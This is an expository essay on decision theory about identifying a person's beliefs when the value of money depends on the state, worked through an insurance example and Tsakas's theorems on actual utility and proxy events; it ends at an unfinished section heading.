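Realists hold that the wife has a belief whether or not anyone represents her choices, and that her choices are evidence of it. Tsakas assumes that an actual belief exists and treats it as an unobservable primitive, which his theory starts from rather than defines. He adds that a reader who prefers the classical view could keep his mathematics and drop the assumption. Baccelli treats the identification of beliefs as an end in itself, and openly acknowledges that this is an assumption. His main reason for it is that we often consult experts to make our own decisions, not to predict theirs.

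His method of stipulating Mr Smith's belief and then testing Savage's procedure against it also presupposes realism, so a conventionalist will object that it begs the question. The downhearted husband bets exactly like a man who thinks his wife has a two-thirds chance of surviving and who would enjoy money just as much if she died. The conventionalist will ask what makes it true that the husband's belief is 1/2 if none of his bets distinguish him from the other man.

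A realist who says that there is a hidden fact about which pair is actual needs to explain why belief differs from absolute speed. Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whatever speed we assign to the solar system as a whole, and most physicists conclude that the solar system has no absolute speed, rather than one we cannot detect.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List give part of an answer in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016). They separate the evidence for a theory from what the theory is about. Economists may take all their evidence from behaviour and still be studying mental states, just as physicists study electrons through the traces they leave in instruments. If our best theories of behaviour refer to beliefs and preferences, we have the same kind of reason to accept them as real as we have for electrons. This answers the objection that whatever we cannot observe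 does not exist, but it does not yet distinguish belief from absolute speed, which our best theories do without.

One pair can be the wife's actual belief and utility only if something depends on whether her belief is 0.1 or 0.9. More choices about the same two states would not depend on this. If she installs a stairlift, for example, it has one value to her if her husband stays paralysed and another if he recovers, and we can rescale those values to fit either probability, just as we can with money. But people's beliefs affect more than their choices among acts. A woman who thinks recovery very unlikely will be astonished if it happens, and a discouraging report from the doctors will not surprise her. She will also say different things to her friends than she would if she thought recovery likely. If these effects are part of what it is to have a belief of 0.1, the two pairs describe different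 women, even though both would make the same bets.

The philosopher David Lewis made such an idea more definite in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). On his account, a person's beliefs and desires are roughly those that make the best overall sense of her, given her behaviour and her evidence. Suppose the doctors have told the wife that the chance of paralysis is 0.3, and she has no reason to distrust them. The most sensible interpretation of her insurance choices may then be that she assigns probability 0.7 to her husband's recovery and values a dollar 3.86 times as much if he recovers as if he doesn't.

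That is a determinate answer, but it creates a problem for the psychologist who wants to know whether she is thinking wishfully. He cannot assume that she believes what her evidence supports, because that is what he is testing. Lewis's account does not require this assumption, since a good interpretation must also make sense of everything else about her. If she dismisses the doctors' figures and has already planned next summer's walking holiday, interpreting her as too hopeful may fit better. The psychologist then needs a lot of information about her, and reasonable people may weigh it differently.

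### What a representation theorem can establish

Philosophers have raised related doubts about representation theorems in general, and most of these doubts would remain even if utility never depended on the state. They apply to the convention because it relies on a theorem to define belief, but some also raise problems for realists.

Lyle Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000), keeps the utilities fixed and changes the scale of belief. If a woman's probability of recovery is 0.9, and we multiply each of her probabilities by 9 and add 1, her belief in recovery becomes 9.1 and her belief in paralysis 1.9. These add up to 11, but her belief in something certain is 10, so her new beliefs do not obey the rules of probability. If she evaluates an act by subtracting 1 from each belief, dividing by 9, and then multiplying by utility, she will rank all acts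 as before. Her choices therefore fit the hypothesis that she has probabilities and maximizes expected utility as well as they fit the hypothesis that she has beliefs of another sort and follows another rule.

Zynda argues that if degrees of belief are real psychological states, a theorem alone cannot show that a rational person's degrees of belief are probabilities. His alternative scale is less damaging to Mrs Smith's project than the rescaling of utilities, because 9.1 is still more than 1.9 on it and anyone can tell which event the woman thinks more likely. Rescaling utilities can reverse that order, even though the resulting numbers still follow the rules of probability.

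In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argue against using representation theorems to define belief. Many psychological experiments have shown that real people violate the axioms, so a definition that applies only to people who satisfy them leaves most of us without beliefs. An obvious repair is to use the representation closest to a person's actual preferences, but this doesn't determine which pair is the person's actual belief and utility, because a pair and its rescaled counterpart generate the same ranking and so come equally close.

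If an agent's belief and utility are by definition the ones that represent her choices, it is also hard to see how decision theory could advise her. We normally think that someone could systematically fail to act on her own beliefs and values, and according to decision theory she should not. But under this definition, anyone whose choices satisfy the axioms is already maximizing expected utility, regardless of her mental states.

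Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), imagine a Zen monk who is indifferent among all things. She still has opinions about what will happen, but no preferences from which to derive them. The devastated Mr Smith is likewise indifferent if his wife dies, so Savage's method misses his belief that she might die. Acquiring desires might change what the monk believes, so we can't simply identify her beliefs with those that would guide her choices if she did want something. We would need to know her beliefs already to tell whether they had changed. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should treat degree of belief as a primitive concept. A primitive need not be mysterious, since we can say a lot about how beliefs relate to evidence, choice and speech without reducing them to any of these.

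Baccelli suggests that philosophers could add state-dependent utility to such arguments. It is useful to them because it arises inside the theory. Even a perfectly consistent agent who maximizes expected utility and cares about money can have beliefs that her bets do not reveal. This counts against what the philosopher James Joyce calls pragmatism, the view that decision theory can teach us everything we need to know about epistemology.

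### Betting rates instead of beliefs

In *De Finetti was Right*, Nau (2001) draws the opposite lesson from the failure to separate belief from utility. De Finetti began his treatise on probability by stating that probability does not exist, meaning that it exists only in people's minds. Nau argues further that no number in people's minds measures pure belief, free of their attitudes to money. People do have rates at which they will bet money on an event, which finance theorists call *risk-neutral probabilities*. The wife's rate for recovery equals her matching probability, which is 0.9 for both of the pairs we began with.

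Nau argues that statistics and decision analysis lose nothing by working with these rates. The rates also respond correctly to new information. Suppose the wife learns a test result that is three times as likely if her husband will recover as if he will not, and that, given whether he recovers, the result does not affect the value of money to her. An analyst who takes 0.9 to be her belief multiplies odds of 9 to 1 by three and predicts that she will now bet at 27 to 1. If her belief was really 0.1, her odds were 1 to 9 and are now 1 to 3. Multiplying by 81 for the relative value of a dollar again gives 27 to 1, so the analyst's mistake about her belief does not affect the prediction.

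Baccelli quotes Nau as writing that true probability "makes sense only when it is regarded as a primitive" and that we learn of it through "unsubstantiated verbal reports". Baccelli takes this as advice to stop inferring beliefs from choices and accept them as primitives. Eriksson and Hájek would welcome that advice, but Nau is probably not giving it. He thinks that measures of pure belief do not exist, so he is more likely warning us what we would have to rely on if we insisted on having them.

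A person's betting rate does not show why she has that rate. Suppose an insurer accepts the doctors' figure of 0.3 for paralysis and offers the wife cover at a matching price. Her rate for paralysis is 0.1, so she declines. She may be more optimistic than the doctors, in which case showing her their figures could change her mind. Or she may already agree with them but have less use for money if her husband stays paralysed, in which case only a lower premium will persuade her. Economists run into this difficulty whenever they assume that people have the same prior beliefs, because people who agree about the probabilities can still bet at different rates. Baccelli lists such assumptions among the reasons why economics cannot give up on identifying beliefs.

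Savage objected to simply asking her what she believes, because a verbal answer has no evident bearing on what a person will do. Baccelli gives a similar reason for using the indirect method, which is meant to find the beliefs a person is prepared to act on. Paying her for accuracy gives her a reason to take the question seriously, but, as the scoring rule showed, it also gives her a reason to shade her answer if she has a stake in the outcome. An unpaid answer avoids that distortion, but its accuracy depends entirely on her honesty and self-knowledge.

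"Unsubstantiated" is still too strong for some reports. If Mr Smith has given forecasts for hundreds of other patients, his colleagues can check whether about half of them survived when he gave them an even chance. A good record is a reason to trust what he says about the next patient, though a weaker one when the patient is his wife. The record also shows only that his forecasts are accurate, and we have to infer that they are what he believes.

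### Utility first, belief second

If choices reveal only the product of belief and utility, we might first measure utility separately, then divide by it to find belief. Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" (1931) does this in three steps.

He begins by looking for an ethically neutral event E for which the agent is always indifferent between "x if E, y if not" and "y if E, x if not". He assigns this event a probability of 1/2. Next, he uses E to compare differences in utility. If the agent is indifferent between "$100 if E, $0 if not" and $50 either way, then the step from $0 to $50 is worth as much to her as the step from $50 to $100. Repeating this with other sums gives a utility scale. Finally, he measures her belief in any other proposition. If she is indifferent between B for certain and "A if the proposition is true, C if not", her degree of belief in it is

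(u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)).

Suppose the second step shows that the wife's utility is proportional to money. She is indifferent between $0 for certain and the insurance policy, which yields $90,000 if her husband stays paralysed and −$10,000 if not. Her belief that he will stay paralysed is then (0 − (−10)) / (90 − (−10)) = 0.1.

The weak point seems to be the neutral event, since the indifference with which Ramsey begins also fits a probability of 1/3 if money has twice the utility when E occurs. In that case "x if E, y if not" is worth

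1/3 × 2u(x) + 2/3 × u(y) = 2/3 × [u(x) + u(y)],

and swapping x and y leaves the total unchanged, just as it does when the probability is 1/2 and the utilities are equal.

A mistake here would not affect the second step, which requires only that a given sum of money count equally in the agent's choices whether it comes with E or without it. The indifference establishes that. The problem arises in the third step, where the formula assigns $90,000 the same utility whether or not the husband recovers. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to the wife when he recovers, her belief in paralysis is 0.9, but Ramsey's formula still gives 0.1.

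Ramsey has a defence, because his ultimate outcomes are complete ways the world might be, which include whether the husband can walk as well as whether the wife gains $90,000. But then no outcome is available in both states, and Baccelli, citing the philosopher Richard Bradley, points out that a theory of this kind cannot express the problem of state-dependent utility, let alone solve it. It also requires the wife to consider options that no insurer can offer her, such as the certainty of a world in which her husband has recovered. Ramsey's method of deriving belief from utility is mathematically sound, since anyone who knew that a dollar was worth 81 times as much to her if he recovered could deduce her belief from a single insurance decision. But Ramsey has no way to learn that ratio from choices among bets.

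Edward Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* (2017) removes the need for a neutral event. A proposition is neutral in Ramsey's sense if the agent always values two worlds equally when they differ only in whether it is true, and many philosophers doubt that any proposition meets this condition. Elliott proves theorems in Ramsey's style that do not assume neutral propositions exist but still measure belief by ratios of utility differences, so the method applies to more people. The theorems address the doubt about whether neutral propositions exist, but not the worry about state-dependent utility. Baccelli's objection applies with or without neutral propositions. Either no outcome occurs in more than one state, or we must assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state where it occurs.

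Ramsey's neutrality is also a stronger condition than we need to read beliefs from bets. It is enough that the agent has no stakes in the event, meaning that an extra dollar is worth the same to her whether or not it happens. Tsakas equates the two conditions in passing, but a wife who longs for her husband's recovery can have no stakes in it, even though the recovery is far from neutral for her.

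### The target of identification

Suppose the wife tells a close friend that she gives her husband one chance in ten, while her insurance choices still yield 0.9. The conventionalist identifies her belief with the probability in the state-independent representation, so her belief is 0.9 and the remark is evidence of something else, perhaps her mood. Nau also uses 0.9, but as a betting rate, and does not claim that it is what she thinks. A follower of Ramsey wants to establish what money is worth to her in each state before inferring her belief. The realist takes her belief to be a state of mind. Her remark and her choices are both evidence about it, and they are consistent if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he is well as when he is not.

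Tsakas's definition of actual utility requires the realist's target, or at least a belief that we can specify without first choosing a representation. He takes preferences and the actual belief as given and derives the utility from them. We could equally take preferences and the actual utility as given and derive the belief, and Baccelli stresses that identifying a person's utility raises the same problem as identifying her beliefs. The case for starting with belief is that we have more evidence about it. The wife can tell a friend roughly how likely she thinks recovery is, and the friend can compare her answer with what the doctors told her. Few people could say whether a dollar would be worth four times or 81 times as much to them in one state as in another.

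## Actual utility, once the belief is known

If we know that the wife gives her husband a 0.1 chance of recovery, we can calculate from her insurance choices how much more a dollar would be worth to her in one state than in the other. Her *actual utility* is any utility function that, combined with her actual belief, reproduces her ranking of acts. Tsakas proves that this condition leaves very little freedom in choosing the function, but the freedom that remains matters. For now we take the 0.1 as given. Tsakas finds it by asking her about a second uncertain event that is connected with the recovery.

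### The theorem

Take any pair (μ′, u′) that represents her choices, such as the pair with a belief of 0.9 and the same utility in both states. Let μ be her actual belief, which gives every state a positive probability. By Theorem 2 of the paper that Tsakas published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026, a utility function u represents her choices together with μ if and only if, in every state s,

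uₛ = αₛ + β × (μ′(s) / μ(s)) × u′ₛ.

Here β is a positive number that is the same for all states, and αₛ is any number and can differ between states. This is the rescaling formula that caused the earlier problem, because it could replace one belief with any other. Now we know which belief to use.

One half of the proof uses the earlier algebra. The probabilities cancel, and neither αₛ nor β changes the order of the acts, so u and μ represent the same choices as before.

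We must also show that no other utility function represents her choices with the same belief μ. Suppose that u and v both do. If two acts differ only in what they yield in state s, they must have the same ranking under u and v, so vₛ is an increasing function of uₛ. We need to show that this function is a straight line with the same slope in every state.

Tsakas starts from an act and improves it in one state, by just enough to add a small amount δ to its expected utility under u. This requires raising utility by 10δ in a state with probability 0.1, and by about 1.11δ in a state with probability 0.9. The expected utility under u is the same whichever state we improve, so she is indifferent between the improved acts, and v must also give them equal expected utilities. The expected gain under v from improving state 1 therefore equals the expected gain from improving state 2. Since the gain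 in each state can't depend on what she was already getting in the other, it must be the same from every starting point. Equal steps in u therefore produce equal steps in v, so v, being continuous, is a linear function of u in each state, and the slope is the same across states because the expected gains are equal. Tsakas finishes slightly differently, by shrinking δ and comparing derivatives. The argument needs at least two states in which she cares what she gets.

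Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, state essentially the same uniqueness result for a known belief as Tsakas, and credit it to David Kreps's *Notes on the Theory of Choice* (1988). Tsakas adds the claim that the resulting class of functions deserves to be called the agent's actual utility. He suspects that others did not make this point because they seldom distinguish an actual belief from one that is merely unique within some model. His definition of actual utility can be used with any method of finding the belief, not only his own.

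### What a dollar is worth to the wife

When the starting pair has the same utility function in every state, Tsakas writes w(s) for the ratio μ′(s)/μ(s). These are the *state weights*. The wife's state-independent pair has a belief of 0.9 in recovery and her actual belief is 0.1, so

w(s₁) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 and w(s₂) = 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9.

A dollar is therefore worth 9 ÷ (1/9) = 81 times as much to her if her husband recovers.

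We can get the same number from her bets without the formula. She would give up $9,000 in the state where he stays paralysed to gain $1,000 in the state where he recovers. If she thought the two states equally likely, that trade would mean that a dollar was worth nine times as much to her if he recovers. But she thinks paralysis is nine times as likely as recovery, so she thinks she is nine times as likely to lose the $9,000 as to gain the $1,000. A dollar must therefore be worth 9 × 9 = 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

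We could have started from a different representation of her choices. The table uses three, with q again standing for thousands of dollars.

| Starting belief in recovery | Starting utilities (recovers; paralysed) | Ratio of starting to actual belief | Resulting utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | q; q | 9; 1/9 | 9q; q/9 |
| 0.5 | 9q; q | 5; 5/9 | 45q; 5q/9 |
| 0.1 | 81q; q | 1; 1 | 81q; q |

The resulting utilities differ only by a common multiplier, which β allows for, and the dollar is worth 81 times as much in every row. Following Nau, Baccelli (2021) attributes this in *Expected Utility in 3D* to the product of probability and utility in each state, which is the same in all representations except for the choice of a zero and a unit. The theorem divides that product by the actual belief.

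Baccelli observes that choices determine most of what decision theorists want from a utility function even before the belief is known. In any state that is not null, they determine how the agent ranks consequences, which differences between consequences are larger, and how averse she is to risk. In the wife's case, the belief adds one number, the 81, and it would add one more for each extra state.

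That number is also sensitive to the belief. If her actual belief in recovery were 0.12 instead of 0.1, a dollar would be worth 66 times as much to her if he recovers, and if it were 0.08, about 104 times. Anyone who measures beliefs near 0 or 1 with ordinary human error should report such ratios only as approximations.

### New information

Suppose she now learns that her husband has been taking an experimental drug, and her belief in his recovery rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Tsakas holds that such news changes beliefs and leaves tastes alone, so her actual utility should be what it was. With a dollar still worth 81 times as much if he recovers, the most she will pay for $100,000 of cover is the premium P, in thousands of dollars, at which

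0.4 × 81 × (−P) + 0.6 × (100 − P) = 0.

This gives a premium of about $1,800, down from $10,000. An analyst who knew her new belief but assumed money was worth the same to her in both states would expect her to pay up to $60,000.

The state weights do change, but their ratio is still 81. Her new bets imply a state-independent belief of about 0.982 in recovery, so the weights are now 0.982/0.4, or about 2.45, and 0.018/0.6, or about 0.03. They change because their average under her actual belief is always 1. Each weight therefore measures the value of a dollar in its state relative to an average that changes with her belief, and only the ratio reflects her tastes alone.

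Some news could change the ratio. If she learned that the drug leaves patients who recover too frail to travel, she might have less use for money even if he walked again. The sensible response is that "he recovers" described the state too coarsely and should have been split into two states.

### Units without levels

Adding a million to the wife's utility in one state doesn't change her bets, as we saw earlier. This remains true once we know her belief, so the theorem leaves the numbers αₛ free. Actual utility therefore fixes how much an extra dollar is worth in one state relative to another (*utility units*), but not which state is better to be in (*utility levels*).

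Utility can have larger units in one state and higher levels in the other. For example, a woman with q thousand dollars might have a utility of 100 + q if her husband recovers and 2q if he stays paralysed, because she would need the money for nursing care. An extra dollar adds twice as much utility if he is paralysed, but she prefers his recovery at every sum below $100,000. With no money, her utility is 100 if he recovers and 0 if he doesn't; with $50,000, it is 150 and 100. If she thinks the two states equally likely, the belief inferred from her bets under state-independent utility is 1/3 for recovery, and the weights are 2/3 for recovery and 4/3 for paralysis.

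If the 100 is moved to the other state, her utility is q if he recovers and 100 + 2q if he doesn't. This woman would rather have her husband paralysed at any sum of zero or more. She has the same belief and weights as the other woman, and would make every bet the same way.

In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, an earlier version of his paper, Tsakas (2022) nevertheless used the weights to rank the states. He interpreted w(s) as the cardinal utility of state s and concluded that the wife prefers her husband's recovery, since 9 is more than 1/9. He correctly showed that, when a state-independent representation exists, w is larger in one state than in another exactly when an extra dollar is worth more there, and he proposed to say that she prefers that state "in this sense". This is harmless as a stipulation, but it is not what anyone means by a wife preferring her husband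 to recover, and it gives the wrong answer for the woman with the nursing bills. It also makes an agent indifferent between the states whenever money is worth the same to her in both. A wife with a utility of 1,000 + q if her husband recovers and q if he doesn't would count as indifferent to whether he recovers.

The way the formula is written makes the ranking look more plausible than it should. When a state-independent representation exists, Tsakas writes the utility of a consequence in state s as the product w(s) × ū(q), where ū is the utility function that all states share. The numbers αₛ have dropped out. Suppose that ū(q) = q and that the wife has just lost $10,000. The product is 9 × (−10) = −90 if her husband recovers and about −1.1 if he stays paralysed, so she seems to prefer him paralysed. But the zero of ū is arbitrary, so we can add 100 to ū. The product is then 9 × 90 = 810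 if he recovers and 10 if he doesn't, and she seems to prefer his recovery. Her choices among acts are the same under both versions, so the apparent preference depends on the analyst's choice of zero and can't be hers.

The published paper is more careful than the 2022 version, though not entirely. The 2022 version gave "state s₁ is preferred to state s₂" as an example of a statement that actual utility makes meaningful. Tsakas replaced this with the statement that a dollar is twice as valuable in one state as in another, which the theorem does support. But he kept the statement that the utility of state s equals w(s), and he still calls w(s) "the utility from state s". "Weight" would be a better word. When the wife heard about the drug, the weight of recovery fell from 9 to 2.45, but she cared no less about having a healthy husband. This doesn't undermine his method of finding beliefs, since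 only units can distort a bet.

Welfare economists draw the same distinction when they compare people. Baccelli notes that, as far as we can tell from choices, utilities in different states are like the utilities of different people when we have no way to compare them. Learning the agent's belief makes some comparisons possible. We are then like a planner who knows that a dollar does 81 times as much for Ann as for Bob and can divide a sum of money to produce the greatest total utility, but does not know which of them is better off.

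For some purposes that is not enough. Koch and colleagues consider a physician who must decide whether to prescribe an experimental drug. The drug would save some patients and kill others who would survive on the standard treatment. Many physicians think it worse to kill a patient of the second sort than to fail to save one of the first, and Koch and colleagues want utilities that can express this. The physician's choices among treatment policies, together with a known belief about how common each sort of patient is, show how much better the right treatment is than the wrong one for each sort, in comparable units. They don't show whether the death of one patient is a worse outcome than the death of the other. Koch and colleagues regard this as a serious gap, because their approach relies on comparing outcomes for patients of different sorts. To fill it, they have the decision-maker also compare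 policies across populations, for example by choosing which of two cities should get a programme. For the wife, the corresponding question would be whether she would rather have a healthy husband and $20,000 or a paralysed one and $200,000, and no insurer can offer her that choice.

### When no single number links the states

The weights w(s) exist only if some representation has the same utility function in every state. The theorem works from any representation, but if none has the same utility function in every state, the comparison it gives depends on how much money the agent already has.

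In Tsakas's example, a wife has a utility of q² if her husband recovers and q if he stays paralysed, where q is a sum of zero or more, in thousands of dollars. Given her actual belief, her actual utility is α₁ + βq² if he recovers and α₂ + βq if he doesn't. An extra dollar adds to her utility in proportion to 2q if he recovers and to 1 if he doesn't. It is therefore worth 20 times as much if he recovers when the sum is $10,000, and 200 times as much when it is $100,000. Below $500, an extra dollar is worth more if he stays paralysed. The claim that money matters more to her if he recovers is therefore neither true nor false until we specify a sum.

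Hidden insurance is a milder case. Suppose her utility is quadratic in both states, but she already holds a policy that will pay $50,000 if he stays paralysed, so her utility in that state is (50 + q)². An extra dollar is always worth more to her there, six times as much at $10,000 and one and a half times as much at $100,000. We can say in which state she values money more, but we can't give a single number for how much more. In the 2022 paper, Tsakas concedes that without a state-independent representation there is no cardinal utility over states, and sometimes no consistent ranking of them either.

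*Living without state-independence of utilities* takes another approach to preferences that violate the usual axioms. It keeps a state-independent utility function and adds a separate factor, which varies with the situation, to capture how states and consequences interact. The axioms also yield subjective probabilities but, as with Savage's, these may not be what the agent believes.

Mr Smith's case tests the theorem, because Baccelli stipulated both his belief and his utility. When Mr Smith is downhearted, he gives his wife an even chance of living, and Savage's method yields a probability of 2/3 that she lives. The weights are 4/3 if she lives and 2/3 if she dies, so a dollar is worth half as much to him if she dies, as Baccelli stipulated. When he is devastated, Savage's method yields a probability of 1 that she lives. The weights are then 2 and 0, so his utility for money is flat if she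 dies, which also matches Baccelli's stipulation.

Suppose instead that he was certain she would survive. The formula would then divide by zero, and his utility for money after her death could be anything. Knowing his belief would still let us distinguish him from the devastated man, which we could not do from his bets alone. Tsakas excludes this case by assuming that the agent gives every state positive probability, which limits the definition only mildly.

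### Is the definition circular?

We derived the 81 from the 0.1, so a critic may object that the 81 can't support the 0.1. The critic may also object that the definition sets utility to whatever value makes the calculation work.

The complaint is right that the 81 can't show we measured her belief correctly. Every belief that gives both states a positive probability comes with a utility function that fits her choices perfectly, so we can't defend the 0.1 by pointing out how well it explains her insurance decisions once we grant that she values money so unevenly.

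This doesn't make the definition circular, because Tsakas takes her belief as given rather than defining it through her utility. Density is defined as mass divided by volume, and that isn't circular either. We can't check a scale using only a density computed from its reading. But if we know the object is gold and the computed density is half that of gold, we should suspect the scale.

The ratio of 81 can be used in the same way. If we have reason to think that no one in the wife's position would value a dollar more than ten times as much in one state as in the other, then the ratio is evidence against the belief of 0.1, or against the assumption that her utility is proportional to money. Before we had the definition, "a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers" was one of many descriptions of the same choices, and no fact could make it false. It is now a claim that other evidence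 can contradict.

Measuring her belief and her bets twice gives a sharper check. After the news about the drug, the theory predicts that she will pay at most about $1,800 for cover. Suppose we measure her new belief and find that it is 0.4, as expected, but she would still pay $5,000. Her bets now imply a state-independent belief of 0.95, and the ratio is 28.5 instead of 81. Each set of choices can be consistent on its own, but the same tastes can't explain both. Either we got one of the beliefs wrong, or the news changed what money is worth to her, or she does not choose in the way the model assumes. A single measurement could not have shown this, because some ratio will always fit one belief and one set of bets.

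To find the wife's belief, Tsakas assumes that she has no stakes in a second event once she knows whether her husband has recovered. A better version of the objection is that this seems to assume something about the value of money to her before we have defined that value. Tsakas recognized the problem in 2022 and defined "no stakes" without mentioning utility: an agent has no stakes in a matter if payment schemes designed to reward honest reports would elicit her actual belief about it. This makes the definitions non-circular, but applying them still requires a judgment about value, since our reason for accepting the assumption will be that we can't see why she would want money more in one case than in the other. So we use a modest judgment about her values to reach a much less obvious one. That seems acceptable, as long as nobody claims that the 81 came from beliefs and choices alone.

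### If she does not maximize expected utility

The theorem attributes the whole gap between the wife's belief and her bets to her utility. This is right only if she combines beliefs and utilities according to the expected-utility formula, and it isn't enough for her choices to look as if she does.

Baccelli shows that an agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms even when both her beliefs and her utilities vary with the act she is considering, provided that the two variations cancel out. Such an agent has no single actual belief to put into the formula, and we could not tell this from her choices.

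A simpler failure can occur even when there is only one belief. Suppose the wife believes the doctors' figure of a 0.7 chance that her husband recovers, and a dollar is worth the same to her in both states. But when she makes decisions about money, she can't bring herself to plan for the worst, and she acts as if the chance were 0.9. Her choices between sums of money in the two states are the same ones we have been discussing, and they have an expected-utility representation. Given her true belief of 0.7, the theorem yields weights of 0.9/0.7 if he recovers and 0.1/0.3 if he doesn't, and we would wrongly conclude that a dollar is worth 3.86 times as much to her if he recovers. The psychologist looking for wishful thinking would find no difference between her belief and the doctors' figure, and would attribute her reluctance to insure to her values, when wishful thinking was the cause.

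## Finding the belief through a second uncertain event

The figure of 0.1 for the wife's belief comes from her answers to two questions about a *proxy*, a second uncertain event that is correlated with her husband's recovery. She has no stake in the proxy once she knows whether he has recovered. Tsakas does not ask her how likely he is to recover.

### Drug or placebo

Suppose researchers are testing a drug that may speed recovery from Guillain-Barré syndrome. The husband takes part in their trial, and a coin toss decides whether he gets the drug or a placebo. His wife knows the odds are even, but not how the coin landed. We ask her how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he stays paralysed. She answers 0.80 for recovery and 0.40 for paralysis.

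We can pay her for accuracy with the quadratic scoring rule. At the end of the year we look up which treatment he got. If he has recovered, we score only her answer for recovery, and if he has not, only her answer for paralysis. Experimenters call this the *strategy method*, in which a person decides in advance what to do in each case and only the decision for the case that occurs counts.

When we used this rule to ask about the recovery itself, it gave her a way to move money into the state where she valued it more. She can't do that here, because her answer for recovery pays out only if he recovers. If she gives recovery a probability of λ, and a dollar is worth γ₁ to her in that state, an answer of r contributes

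λ × γ₁ × (0.8 × [100 − 100(1 − r)²] + 0.2 × [100 − 100r²])

to her expected utility. Since λ and γ₁ multiply the whole expression, they have no effect on which answer is best, and the best answer is 0.8. Her answer for paralysis is accurate for the same reason.

The coin gives the drug an overall probability of 0.50. This must equal the average of her two answers, weighted by the probabilities she gives to recovery and paralysis:

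0.80λ + 0.40(1 − λ) = 0.50.

So λ is 0.25, and multiplication fills in the rest of her beliefs.

| | He recovers | He stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

We want the probability she would have if there were no trial, which is also her probability on the supposition that he got the placebo. That is 0.05/0.50 = 0.10. The 0.25 is higher because it includes the chance that the drug helps him. The table also shows that her probability would rise to 0.20/0.50 = 0.40 if she learned that he got the drug.

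Her opinions about the drug can reveal her opinion about his recovery. The coin gave even odds on the drug. Given recovery, she puts those odds at 4 to 1, so she must think the drug makes recovery four times as likely. Given paralysis, she puts them at 2 to 3, so she must think the drug makes paralysis two-thirds as likely. If his chance of recovery without the drug is μ, then with the drug his chances are 4μ of recovery and (2/3)(1 − μ) of paralysis. These must add up to 1, so μ = 0.1.

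### Conditions on a proxy

Let S be the original set of states and T the possible outcomes of the second matter. Tsakas calls T a proxy for S if it meets four conditions:

- *No stakes, given the state.* Once the agent knows which state in S has occurred, she has no stakes in T.
- *An uninformative event.* There is some event E in T such that her belief about S, given E, is her actual belief μ, the one she would hold if nobody had introduced the proxy.
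- *Objective odds.* Her overall probabilities for T agree with objective probabilities that rest on commonly known facts.
- *Linear independence.* Her conditional beliefs about T, one for each state in S, are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

In the trial, E is the event that he got the placebo. Before she knows the outcome, the wife may well care which treatment he got, since the drug improves his chances. The no-stakes condition requires only that she stop caring once she knows whether he has recovered.

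With two states, linear independence requires only that her two answers differ, but with more states it requires more. Suppose he might recover fully, partly or not at all, and her answers for the drug are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. Their weighted average is 0.50 if she gives these states probabilities of 0.25, 0 and 0.75, but also if she gives them 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or any mixture of the two. A proxy therefore needs at least as many possible outcomes as there are states. A trial with a placebo, a low dose and a high dose might be enough for three states.

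### The theorem and its proof

Tsakas proves in Theorem 1 that, if T satisfies the other three conditions, the agent's actual belief about S is uniquely identified if and only if linear independence also holds.

The proof follows the steps of the drug calculation. Because the agent has no stakes in T given the state, any standard method of paying for accuracy reveals her conditional beliefs about T, one state at a time. If her utility for money is curved, we can pay her in chances of winning a fixed prize. By the law of total probability, her overall belief about T is the average of these conditional beliefs, weighted by her probabilities for the states. We know her overall belief about T from the objective odds, so the weights are the only unknowns in a system of linear equations. The system has exactly one solution if the conditional beliefs are linearly independent. If they are not, other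 weights fit equally well, as in partial recovery.

Multiplying each weight by the matching conditional belief gives her joint belief about S and T. Conditioning that joint belief on the uninformative event E gives μ.

She is still only choosing among acts in the ordinary sense, though their outcomes now depend on her husband's treatment as well as his health. Two answers are enough when there are two states. The method also works for facts that are already settled, such as whether a patient has a certain disease, as long as the agent does not know them.

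### How errors in her answers spread

Suppose that she answers 0.45 for paralysis instead of 0.40. The equation becomes

0.80λ + 0.45(1 − λ) = 0.50,

so λ is 1/7, or about 0.143. Her belief in recovery without the drug is then (1/7 × 0.20)/0.50, or about 0.057. That makes the odds of paralysis 16.5 to 1. Her insurance choices are the same as before, so a dollar would now be worth 9 × 16.5 = 148.5 times as much to her if he recovers, rather than 81 times.

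| Answer for recovery | Answer for paralysis | Implied belief in recovery | Relative value of a dollar if he recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.133 | 58.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.100 | 81 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.057 | 148.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.143 | 54 |
| 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.067 | 126 |

If she answered 0.50 for paralysis, the implied belief would be zero. If both her answers were above 0.50, no weights could average them to 0.50, so we would at least know that something had gone wrong.

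The calculation is less sensitive to errors in her answers when the drug is more powerful. In his 2022 version, Tsakas used a drug that would raise her probability that he recovers from 0.10 to 0.70. Her accurate answers are then 0.875 for recovery and 0.25 for paralysis. If she answers 0.30 for paralysis instead, an error of 0.05, the implied belief only moves from 0.10 to 0.087. Small errors matter much more with a weak drug. If she thinks the drug would raise his chances from 0.10 to 0.12, her accurate answers are about 0.545 and 0.494. Rounding these to 0.55 and 0.49 gives an implied belief of 0.15, and rounding them to 0.55 and 0.50 gives an implied belief of zero.

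Errors of this size are common when people state probabilities. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, finds that the design of the question induces an uninformative default that shifts people's reported beliefs, even when the incentives are sound. His evidence includes data from the laboratory, sports betting and official surveys of inflation expectations. If the wife's answers moved a quarter of the way towards a default of 0.5, they would be 0.725 and 0.425, and the implied belief would be 0.1375. With a default of 0.6, they would be 0.75 and 0.45, and the implied belief would be 0.083. None of these errors would suggest that she expects him to recover, so the method can still give us a rough belief, but its estimate of the relative value of a dollar is much less reliable.

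### A gene and a charlatan

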